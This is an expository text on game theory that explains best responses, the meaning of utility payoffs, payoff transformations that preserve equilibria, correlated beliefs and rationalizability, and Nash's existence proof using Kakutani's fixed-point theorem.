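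Finding a best response to a known σ_-i is easy with any number of opponents, because one only has to calculate the expected payoff of each action and pick the action with the highest. It is harder to tell whether a given strategy is a best response to anything the opponents might do. With one opponent, this means checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which linear programming does efficiently. With two or more independent opponents, the inequalities contain products of the opponents' probabilities, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and a co-author proved that the problem is then NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked for every game would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

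## What do the payoff numbers mean, and which changes to them do not matter?

The calculations so far have averaged payoffs, which treats a gain from 0 to 2 as worth exactly twice a gain from 0 to 1. This is valid when the payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, numbers that represent how a player ranks gambles as well as outcomes that are certain.

### Payoffs as utilities

Nachbar splits the payoff function into two steps. Each action profile leads to an outcome, such as "player 1 wins", and a utility function v_i gives that outcome a number. If players never faced uncertain outcomes, any numbers that ranked the outcomes in order of preference would do. Someone who prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing could have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, or −9, −10 and −100. But the choice between these matters for gambles. An even chance of winning or losing is as good as a draw under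 the first set of utilities, but under the second its expected utility is −54.5, far worse than the −10 for a draw.

We therefore use the player's preferences between gambles to set the numbers. Suppose a player prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Give X a utility of 1 and Z a utility of 0. The utility of Y is then the probability p at which the player is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a player's preferences meet a few conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever gamble the player prefers. The player must rank all gambles consistently, and a strict preference between two gambles must survive small enough changes in their probabilities. The preference must also stay the same when both gambles are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble.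 We can use expected values to compare gambles because we chose the numbers for that purpose.

Two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles exactly when you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant. So only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Whether people meet these conditions is an old dispute, and experiments often find violations. Mariotti pointed out a further difficulty for games in 1996. In the theory of individual choice, a person is imagined facing many different decisions, but changing one player's decision usually changes the whole game, and with it what the others are likely to do. Hammond, in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, summarises a reply in which the game turns, with some probability, into a different decision that only player i knows about, makes and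 is affected by. The others then have no reason to act differently, and player i is in effect betting on what they do in the original game.

Because each player's zero point and unit are arbitrary, two players who both get 2 are not necessarily equally well off. Finding player i's best responses doesn't require comparing players, since only player i's own payoffs matter. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) argues that bargaining is different, because bargainers must decide how badly they want something as well as what they want, and this makes differences in utility comparable between people.

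### Money and selfishness

Suppose the numbers in the contribution game are dollars. Player 1's payoffs equal these dollar amounts only if player 1 cares only about their own money and is neutral towards risk. Such a player contributes when the chance that exactly one of the others contributes is at least 1/3. Now suppose player 1 cares equally about everyone's dollars, so that their payoff is the group's total. When exactly one other player contributes, joining in raises this total from −1 to 7. In all other cases it lowers the total by 1. This player also maximizes their expected payoff, though not selfishly, and contributes when the chance is at least 1/9.

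A player's attitude to risk can also change which actions are best responses. In one of Nachbar's examples, read here as dollars, Top pays 10 only if the opponent plays Left, Middle pays 10 only if the opponent plays Right, and Bottom always pays 4. The better of Top and Middle always has an expected value of at least 5 dollars, so a risk-neutral player never chooses Bottom. But if utility is the square root of the dollar amount and the opponent plays Left and Right equally often, Top and Middle each have an expected utility of about 1.58 and Bottom has 2, so Bottom is the only best response. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (2016) shows more generally that greater risk aversion can only enlarge the set of rationalizable strategies, which are those that survive when we repeatedly discard any strategy that is never a best response to those that remain.

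If a prediction fails because the players are kind, spiteful or cautious, the payoffs may therefore be wrong. An experimenter controls the prizes, but not how much the subjects value them.

### Two changes that leave best responses alone

Multiply player i's payoffs by a constant α_i > 0, and add any function f_i of the opponents' actions:

u'_i(a) = α_i · u_i(a) + f_i(a_-i).

For any two strategies σ_i and τ_i of player i, the expected value of f_i is the same, so it cancels:

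u'_i(σ_i, σ_-i) − u'_i(τ_i, σ_-i) = α_i · [u_i(σ_i, σ_-i) − u_i(τ_i, σ_-i)].

The two differences have the same sign, so player i's ranking of their own strategies does not change, and neither do their best responses. If every player's payoffs change in this way, the Nash equilibria also stay the same. Each player can have a different α_i and f_i. Game theorists call this change to the payoffs a positive affine transformation of the game. It is more general than a change of utility scale, because f_i can add different amounts for different opponent profiles.

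We can use this freedom to simplify the contribution game. We subtract from each of player i's payoffs what player i would get by not contributing against the same opponent profile. Not contributing now always yields 0. Contributing yields −1 if none of the others contribute, 2 if one does and −1 if two do. Player i's best responses depend only on these three numbers.

Adding f_i to player i's payoffs leaves that player's regret unchanged, but multiplying the payoffs by α_i also multiplies the regret by α_i. At (C,N,N) the three regrets are 1, 2 and 2. If we measure player 1's payoffs in units a tenth the size, the regrets become 10, 2 and 2. Player 1 now has the largest regret, although only the units have changed. Taking the sum or maximum of regrets therefore requires comparing payoffs between players, which finding best responses does not.

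Whether a game is zero-sum also depends on the scales. If we double one player's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors, the two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero, but the players face the same choices as before. More generally, if two players rank all mixed profiles in opposite ways, rescaling one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. Opposite rankings of the pure profiles alone are not enough. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace this claim to the 1950s. Textbooks and surveys repeated it for decades before Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou published a proof for finite games in 2009. Khan and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of two-player games.

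*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) studies the larger class of two-player games that become zero-sum when we may also add to each player's payoffs amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. If a two-player game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, coordinating their randomization can improve on it if and only if the game is outside this class.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection is good for everyone

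In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here is one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

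| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both tables, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of each game. Mutual cooperation would make both players better off in the first game, at (3,3) instead of (1,1), but worse off in the second, at (0,0). One therefore cannot tell from best responses alone whether an outcome is good for the group. Within each game the two players agree about which of these outcomes is better, so this conclusion does not depend on comparing one person's utility with another's.

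An ordinary change of utility scale could not have done this, because it adds the same constant to all of a player's payoffs and preserves each player's ranking of outcomes. The players in the second table have different preferences from those in the first. A player who cooperates now gains nothing from the other's cooperation, which was worth 3 in the first table. A player who defects still does better when the other cooperates, getting 2 instead of 1.

 

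Nobody could tell the two games apart by watching people play them, because player 1 chooses a row and never a column. This bears on a dispute about what payoffs are. Nachbar treats payoffs as a record of a player's choices, including those the player would make if offered the outcomes directly. Lehtinen, in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define payoffs in a game, and that payoffs should represent the preferences behind the choices. The two tables show that choices made within the game are not enough on their own to define payoffs.

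### Changes that only preserve the order

If the benefit in the contribution game rises from 3 to 30 and the cost stays at 1, a player's four possible payoffs change from −1, 0, 2 and 3 to −1, 0, 29 and 30. Their order stays the same, so each player's best responses to pure actions do too. Contributing is still best if exactly one of the others contributes, and not otherwise. The pure equilibria are therefore also unchanged.

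Mixtures are another matter. The gains from contributing were −1, 2 and −1, and are now −1, 29 and −1. No positive constant turns the first list into the second. Contributing is now a best response when the chance that exactly one of the others contributes is at least 1/30, instead of 1/3. If all three players contribute with the same probability x, each is indifferent, and the profile is an equilibrium, when

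2x·(1 − x) = 1/b,

where b is the benefit. The lower solution falls from about 0.211 to about 0.017, and the higher one rises from about 0.789 to about 0.983. In the lower equilibrium, a tenfold benefit makes each player contribute less often, because a smaller chance of making the difference is now enough to justify the cost. Each player's expected payoff there falls from about 0.134 to about 0.009.

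### Which changes are safe in every game?

Positive affine transformations never change best responses or equilibria. In their 2024 conference paper *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer asked whether any other transformations have this property. They fixed a finite number of players, at least two, and a finite set of at least two actions for each. Their transformations replace each payoff u_i(a) with h(u_i(a)), where the function h can differ across players and action profiles and need not be continuous. They call these transformations separable because each new payoff depends only on the same player's old payoff at the same profile.

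Their theorem states that three conditions on a separable transformation are equivalent:

- it preserves the set of Nash equilibria in every game with these players and actions;
- it preserves every player's best responses to all mixed opponent profiles, whatever the original payoffs;
- it is a positive affine transformation, with one α_i > 0 for each player and offsets that depend only on the opponents' actions.

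The proof that the first condition implies the second starts with a game in which everyone always gets the same payoff z. Every profile is an equilibrium and must remain one, so against a given opponent profile, the transformation must send z to the same number whichever action player i takes. The proof then gives player i an arbitrary payoff function and every other player a constant payoff of 0. The other players are indifferent among their actions before and after the transformation, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when player i is playing a best response. A transformation that preserves equilibria must therefore preserve player i's best responses.

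To get from the second condition to the third, let one opponent mix equally between two actions while the rest play fixed actions. Suppose one of player i's actions earns z against the opponent's first action and w' against the second, while another earns w and z'. The first of player i's actions is at least as good as the other exactly when z − w is at least z' − w'. A transformation that preserves best responses must therefore preserve comparisons between payoff differences, so equal steps in the old payoffs become equal steps in the new ones, with the same factor for every opponent profile. Only increasing straight-line functions do this.

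The theorem is about changes that are harmless in every game. In a particular game, other changes can be harmless too. In the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, lowering player 2's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 makes cooperating player 2's best response to cooperation. Player 1 still always defects, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Tewolde and Conitzer use a similar example to show why separability matters. A procedure could find strictly dominated actions, those that do worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do, and replace their payoffs with large negative numbers. This would preserve the equilibria of every game, but the procedure has to inspect several payoffs before changing any one of them, so it is not separable.

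### When do two particular games have the same best responses?

An example from Liu (1996), which Tewolde and Conitzer discuss, gives player 1's payoffs in two games:

| | First game: Left | First game: Right | Second game: Left | Second game: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both games, Top is best when the probability of Left is at least 2/3, Middle when it is at most 1/3, and Bottom in between. But no positive affine transformation turns the first game's payoffs into the second's. The payoff differences between Bottom and Top are the same in both games, which requires a factor of 1, but those between Bottom and Middle are half as large in the second game, which requires a factor of 1/2.

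*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) explains when this can happen. Apart from exceptional cases, two games have the same best responses to all beliefs if and only if the same pairs of actions tie for best under some belief and, for each such pair, the payoff differences in one game are a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple can vary from pair to pair. Top and Middle never tie for best, so their payoff differences need not be proportional across the two games. When the probability of Left is 0.52, Top beats Middle in the first game and loses to it in the second, but Bottom beats both of them in both games.

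A stricter notion of equivalence requires the two games to agree on a player's whole ranking of their own mixed strategies, not just on which are best. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) recounts Moulin and Vial's proof that two-player games are equivalent in this sense exactly when they are positive affine transformations of each other.

These equivalences can connect games that look quite different. Morris and Ui are especially interested in games that have the same best responses as one in which all players receive identical payoffs. For example, the contribution game has the same best responses as a game that gives everyone 0, −1, 1 or 0 when zero, one, two or three players contribute, because in both games a player's gain from contributing is −1, 2 or −1 when zero, one or two others contribute. In the game with identical payoffs, however, the players have no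 conflict of interest.

Checking whether two games are related by a positive affine transformation is fast because it only requires solving linear equations and inequalities, but it is computationally hard in general to check whether they have the same best responses when a player faces two or more opponents who mix independently. Morris and Ui's condition instead allows beliefs in which the opponents' actions are correlated.

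## What may a player believe about several opponents at once?

Players who do not know what the others will do have to act on a belief. For player i, a belief μ is a probability distribution over the opponent profiles in A_-i, and the expected payoff of an action under it is

u_i(a_i, μ) = Σ_{a_-i} μ(a_-i) · u_i(a_i, a_-i).

An action is a best response to a belief μ if no other action has a higher expected payoff under μ. With one opponent, a belief is a mixture over that opponent's actions. With two or more, it assigns a probability to each combination of the opponents' actions, so it also describes how one opponent's action is related to another's. A belief is independent if the probability of every combination is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, and correlated otherwise.

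### Correlation without communication

Suppose player 1 in the contribution game knows that players 2 and 3 grew up in the same town, but not which of two towns it was. People contribute with probability 0.9 in one town and 0.1 in the other, and player 1 considers the two towns equally likely. Although players 2 and 3 have never met and each decides alone, player 1 should expect them to act alike. The chance that both contribute is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, the chance that neither does is also 0.41, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.18.

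Each opponent contributes with an overall probability of 0.5. When player 1 believed that the opponents acted independently with these probabilities, contributing had an expected payoff 0.5 higher than abstaining. Abstaining is better under the correlated belief, with an expected payoff of 1.23 against 0.77 for contributing, because player 1's contribution is much less likely to change the outcome.

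Player 1's beliefs about the two opponents are correlated because player 1 does not know the town. Someone who knew it would have an independent belief. For player 1, learning what one opponent did gives evidence about the town, and therefore about the other opponent. If player 1 learns that player 2 has contributed, player 1 should raise the probability that player 3 contributes from 0.5 to 0.82.

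Every correlated belief is an average of independent ones, so we can interpret it as uncertainty about some common cause. In the example, abstaining is best in either town, so it is also best for a player who does not know which town it is.

In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) allow correlated beliefs but note that most of the literature does not. They describe independence as consistent with the motivation behind mixed strategies. If players 2 and 3 each choose by rolling their own dice and player 1 knows the odds, any belief about their joint actions other than the product of those odds is a mistake. Assuming independence also rules out more behaviour, so it gives sharper predictions. A modeller who thinks a common cause matters can include it explicitly in the model instead of leaving it implicit in a player's beliefs.

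However, the argument from dice works only if player 1 knows the odds. In the town example, both opponents randomize independently, but player 1's belief is still correlated. Independence is even harder to defend if a mixture represents other people's uncertainty about a player who does not randomize. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, adopt this reading and call independence "dubious as an assumption (though not necessarily as a conclusion)".

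Correlation can matter even with a single opponent if the player is also unsure of a fact that affects payoffs. The player may then believe that the opponent's action is correlated with that fact, and *Interim Correlated Rationalizability* shows that allowing such beliefs can change the predictions for two-player games.

### An action that only a correlated belief supports

In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein's book, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses one of four actions, M1 to M4. All three players receive the same payoff:

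| Players 1 and 2 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U, L** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **U, R** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **D, L** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **D, R** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

If player 3 believes that (U,L) and (D,R) each have probability 1/2, then M1, M2 and M3 all yield 4 and M4 yields 3. M2 is therefore a best response to this belief.

M2 is not a best response to any independent belief. Let p be the probability of U and q the probability of L. M1 then yields 8pq, M3 yields 8(1 − p)(1 − q), and M2 yields the average of the two. An average can match the larger of two numbers only if they are equal, so M2 can be best only when pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1. Then M2 yields 8p(1 − p), which is at most 2, while M4 yields 3.

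M2 is a hedge for a player who is confident that the others will play (U,L) or (D,R) but unsure which. An independent belief cannot express both that confidence and that uncertainty. If player 3 thinks U and D are equally likely, and L and R are equally likely, then under independence they must expect (U,R) or (D,L) half the time, and M2 gives a payoff of zero in both cases.

The example does not depend on M2 tying with M1 and M3. If M2 paid 5 instead of 4, it would be the only best response to the half-half belief. It would still not be a best response to any independent belief, because it yields at most about 2.54 under the independent beliefs where it does at least as well as M1 and M3.

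### Strict dominance and Pearce's lemma

An action a*_i is strictly dominated if player i has a mixed strategy σ_i that does better against every opponent profile:

u_i(σ_i, a_-i) > u_i(a*_i, a_-i) for every a_-i in A_-i.

The dominating strategy may have to be a mixture, as in another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
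| **Player 1: M** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither T nor M alone dominates B, since B does better than T against R and better than M against L. Playing T and M with equal probability yields 1.5 against either column, while B yields 1, so this mixture strictly dominates B.

Strict dominance is defined without reference to beliefs, but a lemma by the economist David Pearce connects the two. In a finite game, an action is strictly dominated exactly when no belief, correlated or not, makes it a best response.

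One direction is easy. If σ_i does better than a*_i against every opponent profile, it also does better on average under any belief. Since the payoff of σ_i is an average of the payoffs of its pure actions, at least one of them also does better than a*_i under that belief. So a*_i is not a best response to any belief.

For the other direction, suppose a*_i is a best response to no belief. Consider a new zero-sum game between two players, a chooser and an adversary. The chooser picks one of player i's actions, a_i, and the adversary picks a whole opponent profile, a_-i. The adversary pays the chooser the amount by which a_i does better than a*_i:

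d(a_i, a_-i) = u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(a*_i, a_-i).

A mixed strategy of the adversary is a probability distribution over A_-i, so it is a belief of player i. By von Neumann's theorem of 1928, this game has an equilibrium (σ_i, μ). Let v be the chooser's expected payoff there. Because a*_i is not a best response to μ, some action earns more than a*_i under μ and so would give the chooser a positive payoff. The chooser is playing a best response, so v is positive. The adversary is also playing a best response, so no opponent profile brings the chooser's payoff below v. Hence d(σ_i, a_-i) ≥ v > 0 for every a_-i, so σ_i strictly dominates a*_i.

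Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, adapts Pearce's argument from finite games to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the lemma also gives someone who does not accept mixed strategies as real choices a reason to avoid strictly dominated actions, because such an action is a mistake whatever the player believes. They add that the equivalence relies on expected utility and can fail for players with other preferences over gambles.

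The proof needs correlation because the adversary picks the opponents' actions jointly. If we split the adversary into players 1 and 2, who must randomize independently, the proof fails, as M2 shows. Player 3 can gain at least 0.89 by switching from M2 against any independent mixtures, but the action that achieves this depends on the mixtures. No single strategy beats M2 in every case, because it would have to earn more than 4 on average over (U,L) and (D,R), and none of the four actions does.

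### Rationalizability

If player 1 in the three-row game never plays B, player 2 can rule it out. L is better than R for player 2 only when player 1 plays B, and R strictly dominates L once we delete B. After we also delete L, M gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and T gives 0, so only M and R remain.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, turned this kind of reasoning into a solution concept. Start with all the actions, so that X_i(0) = A_i for every player i. Then repeat the following step:

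X_i(t+1) = the actions in X_i(t) that are best responses to some belief giving probability 1 to the opponents' remaining actions, X_-i(t).

The actions that survive every round are rationalizable. In a finite game, the process stops after finitely many rounds. Every player still has at least one action left, because each round keeps the best responses to any belief about the remaining actions.

After one round we have the actions that a rational player might take, after two those that a rational player might take if they believe the others are rational, and so on. Pearce, as quoted by Zoble, assumes that players form subjective beliefs consistent with what they know, that they maximize expected utility given those beliefs, and that the game and these two assumptions are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without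 end.

A player's belief must be defensible in this way, but it need not be correct. In the contribution game, both actions are rationalizable for every player, because contributing is best if exactly one other player contributes and abstaining is best if nobody else does. Rational players can end up at (C,N,N) if player 1 expects player 2 to contribute, while players 2 and 3 each expect nobody else to contribute. This profile is not a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 would do better by abstaining. Bernheim argued that rationality alone does not require anyone to choose a Nash equilibrium strategy, and that it gives no grounds for ruling out a rationalizable one.

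With three or more players, which actions are rationalizable can depend on the beliefs we allow. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* distinguishes "correlated" from "independent" rationalizability. If we allow correlated beliefs, Pearce's lemma applies in every round, so the process amounts to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. We may delete more actions if we require beliefs to be independent.

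In the game with M1 to M4, no action is strictly dominated, so every action survives if beliefs may be correlated. Player 3 can justify M2 by believing that (U,L) and (D,R) are equally likely. If player 1 is sure that player 3 will play M2, they might well choose either U or D, depending on whether they expect L or R, and the same holds for player 2. If beliefs must be independent, M2 is deleted in the first round. The process then stops, because (U,L) with M1 and (D,R) with M3 are both equilibria, and M4 is a best response when players 1 and 2 each mix equally between their two actions. In other games, deleting such an action can lead to further deletions.

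Bernheim also studied a stricter version, point-rationalizability. FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026), in *Who Observes Whom*, explain the difference. Under ordinary rationalizability with independent beliefs, player 1 may give positive probability to two of player 2's actions even if player 2 could never be indifferent between them, because player 1 may be unsure what player 2 thinks. Under point-rationalizability, player 1 must settle on a single mixed strategy that player 2 might be using, and that strategy can include two actions only if both are best responses to the same conjecture held by player 2.

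FayazBakhsh and Fazli then let some players observe others' mixed strategies. If nobody observes anyone, they obtain point-rationalizability or correlated rationalizability, depending on the kind of belief they allow. If everyone observes everyone, they obtain Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, if only one player observes the other, the observed player can still use only strategies that belong to some Nash equilibrium. If player 1 sees player 2's mixture and player 2 knows this, player 2 must expect player 1 to respond optimally to it. Any average of best responses is itself a best response, so player 2's mixture and the response they expect form a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can use any best response to the mixture, including ones that player 2 does not expect.

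### How hard is it to find a supporting belief?

To test whether an action a*_i is a best response to some correlated belief, treat the probabilities μ(a_-i) as unknowns. They must be nonnegative, sum to 1, and satisfy

Σ_{a_-i} μ(a_-i) · [u_i(a*_i, a_-i) − u_i(a_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0 for every action a_i.

All these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the test is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Correlated rationalizability can also be computed in polynomial time, because each round consists of such tests and every round except the last deletes at least one action.

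For an independent belief, each μ(a_-i) is a product of k − 1 probabilities, so the best-response conditions are already quadratic with three players. *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (2014) describes this obstacle to computing CURB sets, which contain every best response to beliefs that opponents play actions in the set.

Tewolde and Conitzer proved this problem NP-hard for three or more players. Their proof translates a known hard problem about graphs into a game. The graph has nodes on the left, nodes on the right, and edges that each join a left node to a right node. The graph problem is to decide whether we can choose K nodes on each side so that every chosen left node is joined to every chosen right node.

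With slightly different payoffs from theirs, the translation works as follows. Player 2 picks a left node and player 3 picks a right node. Player 1 has a safe action that always pays 1, as well as two kinds of risky action:

- for each node, an action that pays K if an opponent picks that node and 0 otherwise;
- for each missing edge, an action that pays a very large amount if the opponents pick its two endpoints and 0 otherwise.

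The safe action is a best response only if no node has a probability above 1/K, so players 2 and 3 must each spread their choices over at least K nodes. The two ends of a missing edge also cannot both have substantial probability. If the large payoff is large enough, it follows that at least K nodes on each side have substantial probability, with no missing edges between them. Conversely, if the graph contains K nodes on each side that are fully joined, the safe action is a best response when players 2 and 3 each mix equally over their K nodes. A fast test for best responses to independent mixtures would therefore solve the graph problem too.

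With a correlated belief, player 1 can assign probability to selected pairs of nodes without assigning it to every combination. K edges in the graph that share no endpoints are then enough, with probability 1/K on each. Fast methods for finding such edges have long existed.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as games grow. For M2, a few lines of algebra settled the matter.

### When do beliefs form an equilibrium?

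Under rationalizability, players can be wrong about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know for Nash equilibrium to follow. If each player is rational and knows what the others are doing, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best response to the others. The conditions are less obvious when players are unsure of each other's actions and the mixtures in an equilibrium represent beliefs.

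Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's belief about the other players' actions a conjecture, and say that a player knows something if they give it probability 1. Something is mutually known if every player knows it, whether or not the players know that the others do.

For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if the payoff functions, the players' rationality and their conjectures are mutually known, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 might play a certain action. Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational, so the action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture. Player 2's conjecture is therefore a mixture of best responses for player 1. The same reasoning applies to player 1's conjecture about player 2, so by the support condition the two conjectures form an equilibrium. The result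 does not require common knowledge, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had written as if equilibrium did.

This argument has two gaps when there are three players. Players 1 and 2 may disagree about player 3, and then there is no single mixture to use as player 3's strategy. Even if they agree, a player may believe that the two opponents' actions are correlated, and an action that is best against that belief may not be best against independent mixtures with the same individual probabilities.

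One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples isolates the effect of correlation. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses W or E. U gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if the others choose (L,W) or (R,E), and 0 otherwise. When player 1 chooses U, they believe that these two pairs are equally likely and that no other pair will occur, so they expect a payoff of 1. It is common knowledge that everyone is rational and thinks each other player is equally likely to take either action. Yet the three half-half mixtures are not an equilibrium, because if players 2 and 3 mixed independently, U would give player 1 an expected payoff of only 1/2, and D would be better. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* develops a solution concept in which players have correct conjectures about each opponent separately but may treat the opponents' actions as correlated.

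For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem therefore assumes more. The payoff functions and the players' rationality must still be mutually known, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, including what each player believes about the others' actions jointly. The players must also have a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Under these conditions, all of a player's opponents hold the same conjecture about that player's action, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

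Independence is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. Players know their own actions, so if player i's conjecture is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever action player i takes. Under the common prior, player i's action then carries no information about what the others do. This holds for every player, so the probability of an action profile is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. The other players' conjectures about player j also agree, because they all come from the same prior.

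Two further examples show that each of the added assumptions is needed. Both examples use a game in which players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants their choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Player 3 can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, players 1 and 2 mix equally and independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and player 3 should refuse it. If player 3 instead assigns probability 3/8 to each matching profile and 1/8 to each of the other two, player 3 still considers heads and tails equally likely for each opponent. But the bet is then worth 2.25, so a rational player 3 accepts it.

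Aumann and Brandenburger show that this can happen with a common prior if the conjectures are mutually known but not common knowledge. It can still happen if everyone also knows that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of steps. They also give an example in which the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior.

Alternatively, one can assume outright that the players agree about each opponent and that their conjectures are independent. Mutual knowledge is then enough for any number of players. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this result but consider it of limited interest, because it assumes the agreement and independence they wanted to explain.

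They concede that knowing what other people will do is a strong assumption, but argue that one can know what other people think. Their example is a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, and so knows what the salesman expects. The buyer may not know that the salesman knows this, so the salesman's conjecture is more likely to be mutually known than commonly known. Mutual knowledge would be enough in a two-player game, but not for the theorem with three or more players.

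The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger also show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game, one can describe players whose beliefs satisfy all the conditions and lead to that equilibrium.

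## Why does every finite game have a Nash equilibrium?

At a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', but this definition does not ensure that a game has an equilibrium. If players cannot randomize, some games have none. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, use an example by James Jordan in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1; otherwise, each gets 0. Three players with two choices cannot all differ from one another, so at every action profile at least one player gets 0 and would gain by switching.

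If each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, nobody can gain by changing, so this mixed profile is an equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

### Equilibrium as a fixed point

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. A fixed point of a correspondence F is a point x that belongs to the set F(x). A Nash equilibrium σ satisfies σ ∈ BR(σ), so it is a fixed point of the joint best-response correspondence BR.

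In his 1950 paper, Nash said that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. In the contribution game, when three players each contribute with probability 0.5, the only profile that counters theirs is (C,C,C). The only profile that counters (C,C,C) is (N,N,N), and (N,N,N) counters itself.

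To prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, it is enough to show that BR always has a fixed point. David Gale suggested that Nash use a theorem published by Shizuo Kakutani in 1941. Let X be a nonempty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Compact means that X is bounded and contains its boundary, and convex means that X contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose a correspondence F assigns to each point of X a nonempty convex subset of X and has a closed graph, a continuity condition explained below. Then, by Kakutani's theorem, F has a fixed point.

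### The proof by Kakutani's theorem

Let X be the set of all mixed profiles, Δ(A_1) × ... × Δ(A_k). Each Δ(A_i) is a simplex, such as a line segment or a triangle, so it is nonempty, compact and convex, and so is the product. Finiteness matters here because a player with infinitely many actions has an infinite-dimensional set of mixtures. The set of pure profiles would not work as X because it consists of separate points, so it is not convex if any player has more than one action.

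Next, BR(σ) is never empty, because a player with finitely many actions always has a best response.

BR(σ) is also convex. Player i's payoff is linear in their own mixture, so any weighted average of two best responses earns the same payoff as each of them and is a best response too. Each player's set of best responses is therefore convex, and so is BR(σ), which is the product of these sets.

This step requires a player's expected payoff to be linear only in that player's own mixture, so it works for any number of players. The set of opponents' mixtures to which contributing is a best response is not convex, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't require it to be. The theorem requires the set of best responses to each fixed profile to be convex.

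The last condition is the closed graph. Take a sequence of profiles σ^1, σ^2, ... that converges to σ, and a sequence τ^1, τ^2, ... that converges to τ, such that each τ^n is in BR(σ^n). We need to show that τ is in BR(σ). For every player i and every alternative strategy ρ_i,

u_i(τ_i^n, σ_-i^n) ≥ u_i(ρ_i, σ_-i^n).

Both sides are finite sums of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so they change continuously with the probabilities. Taking the limit as n → ∞ gives u_i(τ_i, σ_-i) ≥ u_i(ρ_i, σ_-i), so τ_i is a best response to σ_-i. All of Kakutani's conditions therefore hold, and BR has a fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

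The contribution game shows why it matters that BR returns a whole set when actions tie. Suppose all three players contribute with the same probability x. Each player's best response is to contribute if x is between about 0.211 and 0.789, and to abstain outside that range. At the two thresholds, the actions tie, so every mixture is a best response.

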